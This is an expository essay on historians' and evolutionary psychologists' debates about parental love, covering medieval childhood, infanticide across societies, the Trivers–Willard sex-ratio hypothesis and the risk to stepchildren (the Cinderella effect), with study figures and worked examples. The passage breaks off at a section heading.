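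Barbara Hanawalt studied medieval English coroners' inquests, which cover the lower classes too. According to Pollock, Hanawalt found that parents rarely killed their children and often risked their own lives to save them. The inquests contain no laments, so they show more about what parents did than what they felt. Morelli, a Florentine, did express his feelings. Around 1400, after his son died, he reproached himself for having loved the boy without ever making him happy. His remorse would make no sense if he had been indifferent, though deMause quotes him to illustrate a lack of empathy.

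Later historians have mostly sided with Pollock. Works in Progress' *Did medieval people love their children* calls Ariès's view simply untrue and names Nicholas Orme's *Medieval Children* as the leading study for England. Hugh Cunningham surveyed five centuries of Western childhood and found parental love and grief throughout, and as much continuity as change in how parents and children got on. Human Progress, discussing Robert Woods's book on how people in the past responded to the deaths of children, notes that parents who had lost several children often showed their grief less, which does not mean that they had loved those children less.

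Ariès was right about the narrower point that medieval adults did not set up a protected world for children, with its own activities and with adult knowledge kept out. Leites objects that Pollock took him to mean that they could not tell a child of seven from an adult. The protection of children from adult life has changed over time, as have swaddling, wet-nursing and beating. But parents who took a seven-year-old to a hanging could still be heartbroken if she died of a fever.

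### Babies and older children

One pattern in the diaries gives the older historians some support. In every century, parents mourned babies less than they mourned older children. The essayist Michel de Montaigne, who lost five of his six daughters in infancy, wrote that he could not bear the passion for caressing newborns, who in his view had no mental life or recognisable shape to make them lovable.

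Two of the diarists explained why they felt the difference. Josselin wrote of a baby son that "our affections" were "not so wonted unto it", meaning that he and his wife had not had time to get used to him. Melesina Trench lost a daughter a few days old and then a two-year-old son, and wrote that the first loss was nothing compared with the second. She called the girl a little bud, and the boy a blossom that had "safely passed all the earliest dangers". Her reason was partly that the boy had better prospects, and a child's prospects did improve quickly. On Volk and Atkinson's averages, a newborn had a 53% chance of reaching puberty, and a child who survived the first year had a 73% chance.

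### Mothers who wait

The strongest modern case for delayed attachment comes from Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in north-east Brazil where the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes worked as a medic in the 1960s. In *Death without Weeping* (1992) she recalls that it was not hard to save babies from dying of diarrhoea and dehydration with a solution of sugar, salt and water, but it was harder to get some mothers to help rescue a baby they believed was doomed. The women were poor and she knew them personally, so the doubts about diaries do not apply to her account.

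An article in New Internationalist (1994) reports that the mothers hardly saw a birth as a time for rejoicing. People compared infants to little birds, here one moment and gone the next. Mothers sometimes turned away from sickly babies, and this neglect could be what finally killed them. But if such a baby rallied, the same mother might greet the recovery with joy and lasting affection. Women who had neglected a child could later say they lived only for their grown children, including some who had survived that neglect. According to the article, they were not being hypocritical.

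The anthropologists Marilyn Nations and L. A. Rebhun, who also worked in north-east Brazil, disputed this picture in a 1988 article, *Angels with Wet Wings Won't Fly*. They argued that poor mothers there often tried hard to get treatment for sick babies and that clinics and hospitals failed them. They also gave a different reason for the dry eyes at funerals. Many people believed that a dead baby becomes an angel, and that its mother's tears would wet its wings and keep it from reaching heaven. This belief does not explain why a mother would refuse to help with a treatment that worked, but it is a good reason not to mistake restraint at funerals for a lack of grief, in Brazil or in early modern Europe. Scheper-Hughes did not claim that her account held for mothers everywhere.

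Even on her account, the women of the Alto loved their children, though they held back commitment to certain babies for a time. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the primatologist Sarah Hrdy explained such behaviour in evolutionary terms, arguing that selection did not make women automatically devoted to every baby they bear. A woman's commitment depends on her circumstances, including her age, the baby's condition and how much help she can expect. When a baby arrives, its mother may still have a toddler and an older child to feed. If food is short and she gives everything to a baby who is unlikely to live, she could lose the others. Konner (2016) cites Hrdy, among others, for the similar claim that hunter-gatherers' ways of caring for children should vary with the conditions they live in. He calls these patterns facultative adaptations, evolved responses that take different forms in different circumstances.

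Hrdy's theory allows for both devotion and neglect, and it could explain almost anything if it didn't also specify when to expect each. It predicts that mothers will hold back most from weak babies when food and help are scarce, and will warm to the same babies if they grow stronger. Scheper-Hughes saw something close to this.

The Alto babies are also hard to explain if living together and giving care are enough to create kinship. A baby thought to be doomed lived in the same house as its brothers and sisters and had the same mother, but she did not become attached to it until it began to thrive. Holland could answer that a mother who has stopped nursing and comforting a baby has stopped giving the care that creates the bond. But that doesn't explain why she stopped, and the mothers said they stopped because they did not expect the baby to live.

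## Which children get less care: infanticide, weak infants, poverty and the child's sex

Some mothers on the Alto gave less care to babies they expected to die. Infanticide is much more extreme. A parent who kills a baby destroys copies of their own genes, so infanticide seems at first to refute any evolutionary account of parental love.

But selection depends on how many of a woman's children survive in total, and, as Hrdy argued, care for one can come at the expense of the others. The American biologist Robert Trivers built this into his definition of parental investment, which is anything a parent does for one child that improves the child's chances and leaves the parent less able to invest in others. A woman is related to all her children by 0.5, so relatedness gives her no reason to favour one over another. Any reason must come from the other two terms in Hamilton's rule, which are how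 much this child gains from her care and how much her other children, including those not yet born, lose by it.

Suppose a woman is still nursing a two-year-old when she has another baby, and food is short. If she tries to raise both, the toddler has a 50% chance of growing up and the baby a 20% chance, for an average of 0.7 surviving children. If she gives up the baby, the toddler's chance rises to 80%, for an average of 0.8. But if her sister can help feed the children, the toddler's chance is 80% and the baby's is 40% when she keeps both. That gives an average of 1.2 survivors, so giving up the baby would be a serious loss.

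Selection could favour discriminative parental care, in which parents vary their care according to their relatedness to the child, the child's prospects and their own circumstances. If human parents evolved this way, infanticide should be concentrated among babies with poor prospects and parents with little help. Evidence that parents killed healthy, well-spaced babies in good times just as readily would count against the theory.

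### Reasons for infanticide in sixty societies

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson tested this prediction in 1984. From the Human Relations Area Files, an indexed archive of ethnographies, they took a sample of 60 societies that anthropologists had chosen to represent the world's cultures. For each society, they listed every circumstance in which ethnographers reported that people killed newborns or thought it acceptable. The ethnographers mentioned infanticide in 39 societies and described the circumstances in 35. The resulting list had 112 entries, each a circumstance reported in one society rather than an individual death.

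| Circumstance | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The child is not the man's own | 20 | adultery, a father from another tribe |
| The child is unlikely to survive | 21 | deformity, severe illness |
| The parents cannot raise it | 56 | twins, an older child who still needs care, no husband, the mother's death |
| None of these | 15 | girls killed for being girls |

The theory predicted the first three classes, which cover 97 of the 112 entries, or 87%.

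That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It gives a custom that an ethnographer heard of once the same weight as one that ended many lives every year. In *Killing Children*, Daly and Wilson themselves called the archive's descriptions terse and often idealized. They also sorted the cases with the theory in mind, and "cannot raise it" is a broad heading. It includes twins, for example, whom people in many places kill because they consider a double birth unnatural or a bad omen. The anthropologist Gary Granzberg found in 1973 that societies that killed twins tended to be ones where mothers had heavy work and little help. The belief may therefore have lasted longest where raising two babies at once was hardest, even though the people who held it were thinking about omens.

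Much of the list can also be explained without evolutionary theory. Anyone might guess that people who kill babies mostly kill those they cannot bring up. The 20 cases of wrong paternity are harder to guess, because a baby conceived in adultery is usually as healthy as any other. The mother has no genetic reason to want it dead, but her husband has a genetic reason not to raise it. However, he may simply be jealous or ashamed, and not care whose genes the child carries.

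### Younger mothers

A less obvious prediction of the theory is that an older mother should be less willing than a younger one to give up a baby born in the same bad circumstances. A woman of 18 can expect to have several more children, perhaps with a reliable husband, while a woman of 38 may not have another. The older woman therefore has less reproductive value left to protect.

Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy collected the birth histories of women among the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay. An Ayoreo woman often had several short relationships before a lasting marriage, and a baby from one of these had no dependable father. Nearly two in five recorded births ended in infanticide. The share was highest for the youngest mothers and fell steeply with the mother's age. Women who had killed their first babies raised later ones devotedly.

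Daly and Wilson found the same trend in Canadian police records, where teenage mothers were the most likely to kill their infants. Unmarried women had about 12% of the country's babies but committed about half of the killings of infants by mothers. For *Risk Factors for Infant Homicide in the United States* (1998), Mary Overpeck and colleagues matched more than 2,700 infant homicides to birth certificates. A baby whose mother was under 17 and already had a child was about 11 times as likely to be killed as the first baby of a woman of 25 or over. This figure includes killings by fathers and boyfriends as well as by mothers.

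But a mother's age is correlated with many other things. Teenage mothers are poorer than older ones, more often alone and more likely to have hidden the pregnancy. Young people are also more violent in general. Among the Ayoreo, the youngest women were also the least likely to have a husband who would stay. The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but none of these studies isolates the effect of how many more children a woman could have.

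Mental illness is another explanation, but it seems to fit some killings better than others. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (Hrgović, 2025) describes Marks and Kumar's reanalysis of British cases, which found that mental illness was more common among mothers who had killed a child older than six months. Those who had killed younger babies often showed no sign of it. This difference fits the theory, because giving up a newborn in bad circumstances might once have left a woman with more surviving children, but killing a child she had already nursed for years hardly ever would.

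Interviews with women who killed infants give a different impression. *Experiences and perspectives of women who have committed neonaticide, infanticide and filicide*, a 2022 review, covers three studies in which all the women had mental health problems. Most had also faced poverty, violence, an unfaithful partner or a complete lack of help. One projected her anger at her partner onto the baby, who looked like him. If hardship helps to make women ill, both hardship and illness can contribute to the killings. Such studies also miss undetected killings, and Hrgović argues that many of these pass as natural deaths.

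Hrgović places contraception, abortion, stillbirth, neglect and infanticide on a single scale, as adaptive ways of ending investment in a child. Poverty makes several of these more common. But poor women's babies would die more often even if mothers had evolved no such response, because poor women have worse food and less medical care. A link between poverty and infant deaths is therefore weak evidence of an adaptation.

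Infanticide in rich countries is also hard to reconcile with motives that closely track fitness. A Canadian mother who cannot cope can usually give her baby up for adoption, which is far better for her fitness than the baby's death because her genes survive while other people raise the child. Someone who aimed at fitness, even unconsciously, would choose adoption. Such a killing could result from an evolved tendency to feel detached from a baby in circumstances that were once hopeless, or from a breakdown under strain, which selection never favoured.

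### Weak infants and spare resources

Milder differences in care are easier to study. In 1992 the psychologist Janet Mann reported on seven pairs of twins born very early and very small. She watched each mother at home with both babies and compared how much positive attention each twin got. At four months, about half of the mothers favoured the healthier twin and the rest had no clear preference. At eight months, all seven favoured the healthier twin.

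If each mother had been equally likely to prefer either twin, the chance of all seven preferring the healthier one would have been 1 in 128. But seven families is a very small sample. Mothers' preferences also fluctuated over time in Goshen-Gottstein's study of families with twins, triplets and quadruplets, according to *Mother-Twin Interaction during Early Childhood*. A healthier baby may also return its mother's gaze and smile more, so a mother who enjoys being smiled at would favour it without weighing its chances of survival. On the adaptation-executer view, her pleasure in the smile could be the evolved response to a healthy child.

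Beaulieu and Bugental found in 2008 that mothers with few resources gave more to infants at low medical risk, while mothers with ample resources gave more to infants at high risk, such as those born early. Padilla, in a paper on maternal depressive symptoms, social support and child health, similarly summarizes this and related work as showing that the effect of money or attention on how much parents invest depends on the child's health.

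Both results can follow from one rule, which is to put each hour of care where it does the most good. Suppose a mother has a healthy twin and a frail one, and their chances of growing up depend on her daily hours of care like this:

| Hours a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy twin | 0% | 60% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| Frail twin | 0% | 10% | 20% | 65% | 70% |

A mother with three hours to spend does best by giving two to the healthy twin and one to the frail twin, for an average of 0.9 survivors. If she gave two hours to the frail twin and one to the healthy twin, the average would be 0.8. A mother with five hours does best by giving three to the frail twin and two to the healthy one, for an average of 1.45 survivors. Each mother gives the healthy twin two hours because a third would hardly help it. The frail twin needs a lot of care before care makes much difference,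 and only the second mother can provide that much after giving the healthy twin two hours.

The rule gives this answer because the table assumes that returns on care rise steeply for frail infants. If a second hour made most of the difference to the frail twin, the poorer mother should favour that twin too. Testing the rule therefore requires measuring what care does for each kind of child. *Outcomes of parental investment in high-risk children*, a 2013 study, made a start on this. Children played while a speaker on a television talked in a calm or an angry voice. Their reactions depended on the combination of their early medical risk and how much of the family's care they had received, so care did not affect every child in the same way.

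### Why a child's sex might matter

In 1973 Trivers and the mathematician Dan Willard proposed that parents in good condition should favour sons and parents in poor condition should favour daughters. They were thinking mainly of mammals in which a few males father most of the young, but suggested that the idea also applied to people, with social status in place of bodily condition.

Their argument starts from the fact that every child has one father and one mother, so if there are equal numbers of men and women, both sexes must have the same number of children on average. But the number can vary much more among men than among women, because a rich man may have several wives while a poor man has none.

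Suppose that half of the families in a population are well off and half are poor, and that children mostly keep their parents' position. Sons have 3.5 children on average if their family is well off and 0.5 if it is poor. Daughters have 2.2 if their family is well off and 1.8 if it is poor. Across the population, both sexes average 2. A well-off couple gets 1.3 more grandchildren from a son than from a daughter, and a poor couple gets 1.3 more from a daughter than from a son. Selection would favour a bias towards sons in well-off parents and towards daughters in poor parents.

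The advantage disappears if men's success does not vary more than women's. In a strictly monogamous society where everyone marries, the sons' figures might also be 2.2 and 1.8, and neither kind of family would gain by favouring either sex. The hypothesis also requires that parents' condition carries over to their children.

These totals indicate which sex is better to have, but which child to feed depends on how much one more meal would help each. A rich family's son might marry well without further help, while the same help could greatly improve his sister's prospects. Choi, Roh and colleagues (2022) modelled this mathematically in *Reformulation of Trivers–Willard hypothesis for parental investment* and concluded that the best strategy depends on the shape of the curve linking investment to each sex's success, not on which sex's success varies more.

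The hypothesis makes two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a mother's body shifts the odds of having a boy or a girl. The second is that parents treat sons and daughters differently and choose between them by abortion or infanticide. *Socioeconomic status influences sex ratios in a Chinese rural population* describes this second claim as an extension of the original prediction.

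### How parents treat sons and daughters

In 1979, the anthropologist Mildred Dickemann made the best-known case that parents treat sons and daughters differently. Under British rule, officials in north India had found that some of the highest-ranking families, especially among the Rajputs, killed most or nearly all of their newborn daughters. These families were rich, so poverty is an unlikely explanation. Dickemann pointed out that women there married men of higher rank. Daughters of the top families had nobody above them to marry, while sons could take wives and concubines from below. Lower-ranking families, whose daughters could marry up, were much less likely to kill girls.

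Lee Cronk found the opposite bias, in favour of daughters, among the Mukogodo of Kenya, former hunter-gatherers who had taken up herding and ranked below all their neighbours. Mukogodo men had trouble affording wives, but the women could marry into richer groups nearby. In 1986 there were 98 girls and only 66 boys under five, a shortage of boys that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Parents took daughters to the clinic more often than sons, though most told Cronk they would rather have boys.

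Their answer fits Alexander's view that behaviour can follow fitness without people knowing it. It is also evidence against the idea that local custom directly determines how parents act, because these parents acted against the preference they had learned to express.

The missing boys have another possible explanation. *Understanding Sex Differences in Childhood Undernutrition* notes that male infants are more vulnerable than females in many mammals, so where food is short, more boys than girls may die even if parents treat them alike. But this would not explain the clinic visits, because sicklier boys should have needed more of them.

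Marriage payments are a more serious difficulty in both cases, because parents who cared only about property would have favoured the same sex as parents who cared about grandchildren. In north India a bride's family paid a dowry, so a daughter could be ruinous. Among the Mukogodo the groom's family paid in livestock, so a daughter brought in wealth. Dickemann argued that dowries are large because families compete for high-ranking husbands, which makes dowries part of the same reproductive contest. That may explain why the custom exists, but a father's wish to keep his land would be enough to explain why he favoured sons. To separate the two motives, researchers would need a society where, among families of a given rank, the sex that costs more at marriage also brings more grandchildren.

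Inheritance can reverse the prediction. Eckart Voland and colleagues (1997) compared farming districts in Germany in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Infant sons of well-off farmers survived relatively well where there was room for new farms, but did worse in comparison with their sisters where all the land was taken, probably because a second son there could only compete with his brother for one farm.

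Large surveys in rich countries have found very little evidence that higher-status parents favour sons and lower-status parents favour daughters. In *Sociobiology, Status, and Parental Investment in Sons and Daughters*, Jeremy Freese and Brian Powell (1999) used a national survey of American eighth-graders and their parents and found almost no sign of either preference across many kinds of investment, including money and time. Matthew Keller, Randolph Nesse and Sandra Hofferth (2001) also found no effect in the United States. In *Parental Status and Gender Preferences for Children*, Kolk and Schnettler (2012) tested whether Swedish parents' decisions to have another child depended on their status and the sex of the children they already had. The decisions did not follow the predicted pattern on any of a wide range of status measures.

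A parent's own sex may influence whether they prefer sons or daughters more than their status does. *Sexual conflict and the Trivers-Willard hypothesis*, a 2018 study, found that women preferred daughters and men preferred sons, which the original Trivers-Willard hypothesis does not predict.

### Whether status affects sex at birth

In most populations, women give birth to about 105 boys for every 100 girls. The ratio is higher where parents strongly prefer sons and can learn a baby's sex before birth. *Girls start life on an uneven playing field* gives a 2017 figure of 110 for India. There, a raised ratio among richer families may mean only that they can afford a scan and an abortion. The bodily version of the hypothesis must therefore be tested in populations where parents do not select their babies' sex.

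Kolk and Schnettler (2016), in *Socioeconomic status and sex ratios at birth in Sweden*, examined more than three million births between 1960 and 2007. They measured status in six ways, including earnings, wealth and education, both at conception and at birth. None of these measures predicted whether a woman had a boy, either when they compared different women or when they compared the same woman as her status changed. Wu (2021), in *Maternal stress and sex ratio at birth in Sweden*, used records covering two and a half centuries and found that most measures of stress had no significant effect either.

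The newest human test is a survey by Sarkadi, Szász and Rosivall (2024), *Socioeconomic status and sex ratio in the contemporary Hungarian population*. Unlike most researchers, they first checked whether the hypothesis should apply. Among 1,572 people who had probably finished having children, growing up in a better-off home did not raise men's number of children any more than women's. Better-off parents therefore had no reproductive advantage to gain from having more sons, and status did not predict children's sex in the country as a whole. Among siblings from Budapest who had grown up in similar conditions, better-off families had slightly more boys, but most of the overall tests on that group were not significant, and it was only one of four comparisons.

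Some evidence links parents' living arrangements to the sex of their babies. *Partnership Status and the Human Sex Ratio at Birth* examined 86,436 American births and found that 51.5% of babies were boys if the parent had been living with a partner before the birth or conception, against 49.9% if not. Differences in income, education and age did not explain the gap, which was larger when siblings were compared with each other. The gap might be an evolved adjustment, or it might arise because more male pregnancies fail when the mother is under strain.

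Animal studies seem to support the hypothesis more than human studies do. *Maternal Condition Does Not Influence Birth Sex Ratios in Anubis Baboons* describes Cameron's review of more than 400 studies of mammals. About a third gave significant support, and only a few found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Of the 25 studies that measured the mother's bodily condition around conception, 22 supported the hypothesis. Chance alone should produce a significant result in the predicted direction in only about one study in 40, so it could explain the overall result only if thousands of unsupportive studies had gone unpublished. Human studies mostly use income or education, which may be poor guides to a woman's bodily condition in a country where nearly everyone has enough to eat.

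Selective reporting is a bigger worry in human research because the effects are smaller. Suppose that high status raised the share of boys by one percentage point. A study comparing 500 high-status births with 500 low-status ones would usually miss this effect, because only a difference of more than about six points would be statistically significant. Any significant result would therefore be at least six times too big, and journals have tended to prefer significant results. Detecting a one-point difference reliably takes nearly 40,000 births in each group. Andrew Gelman and David Weakliem (2009) made this argument in *Of beauty, sex, and power* about a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. The claim rested on an eight-point gap in a sample of about 3,000 people. By this standard, the Swedish registers deserve far more weight than dozens of small studies.

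Studies of billionaires have produced both kinds of result. A 2009 study found that billionaires had unusually many sons. *Revisiting a Sample of U.S. Billionaires* used more complete data and separated people who had inherited their money from those who had made it later in life. Male heirs had more sons than the general population, but self-made men did not, and heiresses had far fewer. One could explain each result after the fact, for example by saying that only wealth at conception matters, but an explanation that fits the male heirs makes the result for heiresses harder to explain.

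Defenders of the hypothesis sometimes argue that status need not affect men's reproduction more than women's today, as long as it did among our ancestors. This is reasonable, and Symons made the same argument about adaptations in general. But it makes the Swedish results more damaging, because if people inherited a mechanism that responds to high status with more sons, it should still work in modern Sweden, just as people there still like sugar. The remaining defence is that the mechanism responds to hunger or body fat and not to income, in which case studies of rich families were never good tests of it.

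## Are stepchildren at greater risk than genetic children?

Relatedness might explain differences in care within stepfamilies, where a stepparent raises a child who is usually no relation, although it cannot explain why a mother neglects one of her own children. Daly and Wilson reasoned that if selection directed parental love towards a parent's own offspring, stepparents should on average feel less of it for their stepchildren. They therefore expected stepparents to give less to stepchildren than to their own children, and to mistreat them more often. They named this difference the Cinderella effect.

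Daly and Wilson expected stepparents to give some care. In *The “Cinderella effect”*, they describe care for a partner's children as mating effort, which is anything an animal does to win or keep a mate. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, review evidence that birds tend to feed a new mate's existing young in species where pairs stay together for years, and more often kill them where partnerships are short. Human partnerships can last for years, and stepfamilies are probably ancient. Children in many hunter-gatherer groups are more likely to live with a stepfather than children in any modern country.

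Daly and Perry regard the killing of stepchildren as a by-product of weaker affection. Any small child can be maddening, and love usually stops a parent from lashing out. If stepparents love a child less, more of them will lose their temper, and a few will kill. Killing a stepchild could in principle be an adaptation instead. Male langur monkeys that take over a troop kill nursing infants, and the mothers then become fertile sooner and bear the newcomers' young. Daly and Perry reject this explanation for humans because such killings are very rare, expose the killer to prison or revenge, and are remarkably inefficient. Post-mortems often find injuries from weeks or months of earlier assaults, which only made the child need more care.

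### How the ratio is calculated

The best-known figures come from Canada, where genetic fathers beat 74 children under five to death between 1974 and 1990, and stepfathers beat 55 to death (Daly and Wilson, 2001, *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination*). But in an average year, about 1,665,000 children of that age lived with a genetic father and only about 10,000 with a stepfather. The annual rate was therefore 2.6 deaths per million children living with genetic fathers and 321.6 per million living with stepfathers, which is over 120 times as high.

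Even the higher rate is less than one death a year for every 3,000 small children with a stepfather. In England and Wales, fathers kill about 20 of the more than 12 million children each year, and the police record about five of the killers as stepfathers, according to The Conversation's *The Cinderella effect*.

The ratio is very sensitive to the number of young children who have stepfathers, because that number is low. If the Canadian figure were 20,000 instead of 10,000, the ratio would halve. Adding 10,000 children to those living with genetic fathers would change the ratio by less than 1%.

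British estimates of the risk varied with the estimated share of children who lived with a stepfather. In England and Wales, genetic fathers killed 247 children under five between 1977 and 1990, and stepfathers killed 131. Clarke had estimated from household surveys that 5% of children that age lived with a stepfather, which makes the risk to stepchildren about nine times as high. But Clarke's figure counted genetic fathers who had married the mother after the birth as stepfathers. Daly and Wilson later put the share below 1%, which raises the ratio to at least 52.

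Marriage also affects the Canadian ratio. The table gives the number of children under five whom fathers beat to death each year, per million living with that kind of father.

| | Married to the mother | Living with her unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fathers | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| Stepfathers | 70.6 | 576.5 |

Stepfathers were about 40 times as dangerous as genetic fathers among married men, and about 19 times as dangerous among unmarried men. The overall ratio is much higher than either because half of the stepfathers were unmarried, compared with 3% of the genetic fathers. These figures are rough because married stepfathers killed only six children. Daly and Wilson suggest that many men avoid marrying because they don't want full responsibility for stepchildren. If so, controlling for marriage removes some of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

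### The British replication and the argument over it

*Child homicides by stepfathers* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, 2019) repeated the British study with killings from 2000 to 2015 and much better population figures. Three large surveys indicated that about 1.8% of under-fives in two-parent homes lived with a stepfather, and that the share rose by about one percentage point with each year of age. Genetic fathers of under-fives therefore outnumbered stepfathers by about 55 to 1 in the population, but only by 3.5 to 1 among killers. This means that stepfathers killed at about 16 times the rate of genetic fathers.

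| Fathers compared | Killings by genetic fathers | Killings by stepfathers | Risk to stepchildren (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child under 5, all fathers | 176 | 50 | 16 times (11 to 23) |
| Child under 5, father known to live with child | 55 | 11 | 11 times (6 to 22) |
| The same, allowing for father's age | 55 | 11 | 6 times (3 to 12) |
| Child 5 to 17, all fathers | 80 | 19 | 1.9 times (1.2 to 3.1) |
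| Child 5 to 17, father known to live with child | 24 | 3 | 1.0 times (0.3 to 3.3) |

Nobes and colleagues compared only men who lived with the child, because police officers may call a mother's boyfriend a "stepfather" even if he lives elsewhere and hardly knows the child, whereas the surveys counted only men in the household. Age also affects the comparison, because stepfathers tend to be younger than genetic fathers, and younger men in both groups kill more often.

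The lower ratios are based on few cases. The figure of six comes from eleven killings by stepfathers, and researchers knew whether the father lived with the child for only about half of the deaths of children under five. The finding that older stepchildren face no extra risk from men they live with is based on three killings, which are too few to rule out a threefold risk.

Daly replied in *“Cinderella effects” in lethal child abuse are genuine and large* (2022) that the new British data were useful but the accompanying critique contained factual errors. He said that many studies in several countries, including Britain, had found ratios of 100 or more for fatal batterings. Nobes (2023) responded in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”* that Daly had largely accepted the new analysis without admitting what it implied for the older claims, and had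 said very little about fathers' ages. Both accept that young stepchildren are at increased risk.

Part of the disagreement is over which deaths to count. Daly's claim concerns batterings, while the ratio of 16 covers every kind of killing. In the newer British data, stepfathers had beaten 39% of their young victims to death and genetic fathers 18%, so the ratio for beatings alone is about 34. Including shaking as battering, as Daly and Perry define it, lowers the ratio to about 21, and both figures are well below 100.

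The older British claim depends on the estimate of how many children had stepfathers. Between 1977 and 1990, genetic fathers beat 117 children under five to death, and stepfathers killed 103 the same way. If 1.8% of children that age had stepfathers then, as in the newer surveys, the rate of fatal beatings by stepfathers was about 49 times the rate by genetic fathers. The ratio passes 100 only if the share was below 0.9%, which is possible for the youngest victims. Daly and Perry cite a sample of battered babies from the south of England in which the accused included 14 genetic fathers and 15 stepfathers. In the general population, genetic fathers of children that age outnumbered stepfathers by more than 100 to 1.

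The average for under-fives also hides a peak in the second year of life. Stepfathers killed 21 one-year-olds and genetic fathers killed 22, though only about 1.5% of live-in fathers of one-year-olds were stepfathers. The ratio for one-year-olds is therefore about 60, before adjusting for the man's age or where he lived.

Nobes and colleagues criticized both the Canadian and British studies for counting boyfriends who lived elsewhere as stepfathers. Daly has a good answer for the Canadian study, because he and Wilson had stated in 2001 that their published estimates for stepfathers excluded these men.

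### Whether biased records could explain the effect

The philosopher David Buller suggested in 2005 that stepchildren's higher recorded risk might come entirely from biased records. An official who expects stepfathers to be cruel may suspect murder when a stepchild dies, but believe a genetic father who says his child fell.

In *Reply to David Buller*, Daly and Wilson calculated how large this bias would have to be. To match the rate at which stepfathers killed, Canadian genetic fathers would have had to beat more than 500 small children to death undetected each year, in addition to the four a year that the police knew about. Yet fewer than 400 Canadian children under five died each year from all causes other than disease and congenital conditions.

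This rules out bias as the whole explanation, but a smaller bias could still inflate the ratio. Buller concluded from a Colorado panel's review of children's deaths that officials were over eight times as likely to record fatal abuse by an unmarried stepfather as by a genetic parent. Daly and Wilson objected that the panel's figures do not support this. Officials had originally recorded maltreatment in 86% of the deaths that the panel attributed to unrelated people, including mothers' boyfriends, which is twice the 43% for deaths it attributed to parents. Buller's figure of eight is a ratio of odds (86:14 against 43:57). For relatives other than parents, a group that included stepparents, the share was 47%, almost the same as for parents. Even a twofold bias in the British records would only cut a ratio of 16 in half, to eight.

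Surveys of children avoid the possible bias of officials who suspect stepparents more readily. In a Korean survey of primary school pupils, 40% of those with a stepparent reported severe beatings, compared with 7% of those living with both genetic parents. In an American telephone survey by Gelles and Harrop, however, the 117 stepparents were no more likely than genetic parents to admit assaulting a child. Daly and Wilson doubted that people who hit children would agree to the interview and tell the truth.

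### The Swedish figures

In 2000 Temrin, Buchmayer and Enquist reported that stepchildren in Sweden were at no extra risk of being killed, and presented this as evidence against the evolutionary prediction. They had compared killings with the living arrangements of all children up to 15. But most victims were much younger than the average child, and few toddlers have a stepparent, so the comparison greatly overestimated how many killings stepparents would commit if stepchildren were at no extra risk.

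Daly and Wilson asked Temrin for population figures for children aged one to four. Stepparents had killed four children of that age and genetic parents 53, but steprelationships made up 0.89% of the parent-child pairs. The risk from a stepparent was therefore about eight times as high. Four killings is a small number, but if the risks were equal, four or more would occur by chance less than once in 500 times.

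Temrin has since found an excess too, in *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (2024), which examined killings by fathers between 1965 and 2009. Stepchildren were at about twice the risk of children living with both genetic parents, and at almost six times the risk if they were under five. Stepfathers killed 15 children in 45 years, or about five a year for every million stepchildren, compared with about two per million for children living with both genetic parents.

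But the children at greatest risk lived with lone genetic fathers. Among children under five, their risk was ten times that of children living with both parents. Relatedness cannot explain this, so other circumstances can evidently matter at least as much as living with a stepparent. Temrin also found that stepfathers and lone fathers in the general population had more mental health problems, and more convictions for violence and illegal drugs, than fathers living with their children's mother.

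The motives for the killings fit Daly and Wilson's account better. Eight of the 15 killings by stepfathers happened during a conflict with the child, usually while the stepfather was trying to stop it crying or to punish it. The same was true of 15 of the 84 killings with a known context by fathers in families with both genetic parents, and of none of the 13 by lone fathers.

Many killings by genetic parents differ in kind from those by stepparents. Nordlund and Temrin, in *Do Characteristics of Parental Child Homicide in Sweden fit Evolutionary Predictions?*, found that 38% of the genetic parents who killed a child then killed themselves, while none of the stepparents did, though they concluded that the evolutionary model explained little overall. *Evolutionary psychological perspectives on filicide are applicable in modern-day Norway* reports that, in a small national sample, 31 of 35 genetic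 parents who had killed a child had a mental disorder, while none of the stepparents did. A suicidal father may believe he is rescuing his children by killing them. His crime is poor evidence that he didn't love them, whereas beating a baby for crying is much closer to the failure of affection that Daly and Wilson had in mind.

### Food, school fees and time

Killings are too rare to show how most stepparents behave. Daly and Wilson expected a similar but milder difference in everyday care, and researchers have found one in several countries.

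Using American household surveys and allowing for income, the economist Anne Case and colleagues found that families with a stepmother spent less on food and that the children had fewer medical check-ups. In families with a stepfather, children lost out more on large expenses such as tuition fees. Some of this gap may arise because an absent genetic parent pays for some things, but that is less likely to explain the missed check-ups.

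Other researchers observed families directly. In a village in Trinidad, the anthropologist Mark Flinn found that stepfathers spent less time with the children than genetic fathers did, and that a larger share of their interactions with the children were hostile. The difference was smaller when the mother was present. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Frank Marlowe saw stepfathers look after their stepchildren in camp but never play with them.

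Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster examined the idea that stepfathers' care is a form of courtship, meant to please the child's mother. They used reports from men in Albuquerque and, with another colleague, from Xhosa high school students in South Africa. If men cared only about having descendants, they would keep supporting their own children after leaving the mother and give stepchildren nothing. If they cared only about pleasing a partner, they would give a stepchild at home as much as a genetic child, and give their own children nothing after a separation. Both motives mattered, as men gave more time and money to genetic children than to stepchildren, and more to children they lived with than to those they didn't. The second result is weaker evidence of courtship, because a father who has moved out also has fewer chances to help with homework.

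Courtship need not be a stepparent's only motive for caring for a stepchild, since some stepparents report parental feeling for unrelated children. In a group of well-established, middle-class American stepfamilies that Lucile Duberman interviewed, 53% of stepfathers and 25% of stepmothers said they had some parental feeling for their stepchildren. These families were unusually successful, so the shares among stepparents in general were probably lower.

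### Relatedness, late arrival and the kind of man

Stepfathers differ from genetic fathers in more than relatedness. If they are poorer, younger or more violent, they might harm children more often even if relatedness made no difference.

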